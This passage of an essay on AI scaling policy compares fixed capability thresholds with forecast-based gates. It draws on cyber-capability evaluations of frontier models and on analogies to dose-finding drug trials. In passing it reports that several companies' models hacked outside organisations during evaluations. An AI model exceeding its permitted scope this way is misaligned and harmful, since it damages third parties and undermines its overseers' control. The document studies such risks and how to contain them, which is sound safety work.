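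Other evidence suggests that the jump was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Anthropic's forecast about its competitors was also inaccurate. It expected another company to need six to eighteen months to match Mythos's cyber abilities, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

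The institute describes its curve as imperfect and "not a future prediction", and never offered it as a gate. It doesn't know whether the two models mark a new trend or an isolated jump. Its revisions moved the curve in the right direction, as refitting should. But such revisions come too late for a gate, because a developer can correct a forecast only after training the model that proved it wrong.

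The tests were reaching their limits. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the institute couldn't determine the longest task it could complete. In a harder test, a simulated attack on a company network, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7 to 65 percent. A fixed threshold at 50 percent would be no easier to apply to such results than a forecast.

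A small calculation shows how the two gates would respond to a jump like this. Suppose a developer trains a new model every four months and doesn't want to train one with a horizon above 8 hours until it has better safeguards. (Both numbers are invented.) A plain fixed-threshold gate lets it train the next model unless the current one has reached 8 hours, while a model-based gate lets it do so unless the next model is forecast to exceed 8 hours. The developer could also use a fixed threshold with a sixfold buffer, and stop once the current model reaches 80 minutes. The table gives the longest horizon, in hours, that a permitted model could have under three assumptions about growth.

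| Gate | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Every 4.7 months, and the next model is 7 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, no buffer | 11.3 | 14.4 | 40.5 |
| Forecast, 8-month doubling | 8.0 | 10.2 | 28.6 |
| Forecast, 4.7-month doubling | 6.3 | 8.0 | 22.5 |
| Fixed threshold, sixfold buffer | 1.9 | 2.4 | 6.8 |

(The seven months come from Epoch AI's index, which measures cyber capability differently, so the last column is only a rough illustration.)

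Both forecasts do better than a fixed threshold without a buffer, which lets the developer cross the limit before it stops. When the next model is well ahead of the trend, however, both forecasts allow a horizon about three times the limit or more. Only the sixfold buffer prevents this, and only because the jump is less than sixfold. The buffer might make the developer stop 12 to 21 months earlier than it needed to, since a horizon would take that long to grow from 80 minutes to 8 hours at these rates.

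### The case for each gate, and for a forecast with a hard stop

A fixed threshold is most useful when nobody trusts the forecast. It can catch a surprising model regardless of the forecast, provided the test can still measure the model's capabilities. Outsiders can check whether the developer followed the rule. A developer under commercial pressure also has fewer ways to change the result than with a forecast, which it could adjust by choosing another curve, period or prior, much as analysts can tune the CRM.

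But a fixed threshold constrains a developer only while the developer keeps it. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a trial, the rule is written into a protocol, and investigators need an ethics committee's approval to change it. A voluntary AI policy has no such check, so the company that wants to take the next step can also rewrite the rule. Fixed tests can also go out of date, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping them.

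The best argument for a forecast is that it can provide a warning before the dangerous model exists. Developers may need months to build safeguards, and a failed test at the current step gives them no notice. Testing a model can also cause harm. Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported in 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations during evaluations. Developers that wait for a test result have to take that risk first, and a forecast could give them a reason to strengthen the test environment beforehand.

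A developer could use both fixed thresholds and forecasts. In model-based trials, investigators usually add fixed safety rules that the model can't override. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) uses the limit of one level at a time, the coherence rule, and a separate safety criterion. Investigators may not use a dose that fails this criterion, and they end the trial if every dose fails it.

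For AI, this would mean that a developer could use a forecast to stop scaling before the fixed line but never to go beyond it. The developer would also stop when a test became too easy to measure the model, as the institute's longest tasks had for Mythos Preview. The line would need a buffer based on the largest jump that seems credible, not the average trend. In the example above, a model seven months ahead of a 4.7-month trend would have about five times the horizon of the one before it, so the developer would have to stop at about 95 minutes to stay under 8 hours.

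Most of the protection would then come from the hard stop, and the forecast would mainly help the developer plan. The same may be true in trials, where Liu and colleagues argued that safety rules leave few decisions to the model.

One rule in the 2025 trial design would be dangerous to copy in AI scaling. If no patient has had a DLT at any dose so far, the investigators raise the dose without waiting for the statistical model's recommendation. In a trial, where DLTs are common near the target dose, this saves time at doses that are probably too low. In AI, a developer would expect a clean record both when there is no danger and shortly before a rare failure.

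A hard stop also requires time to discover failures. Investigators in a phase I trial usually watch each group for a few weeks before they raise the dose. Amodei has proposed a similar wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The Gemini hacks happened in May, and Google disclosed them in September. Google may have known about them much earlier, but if failures can go unnoticed for even half that interval, 14 days is too short.
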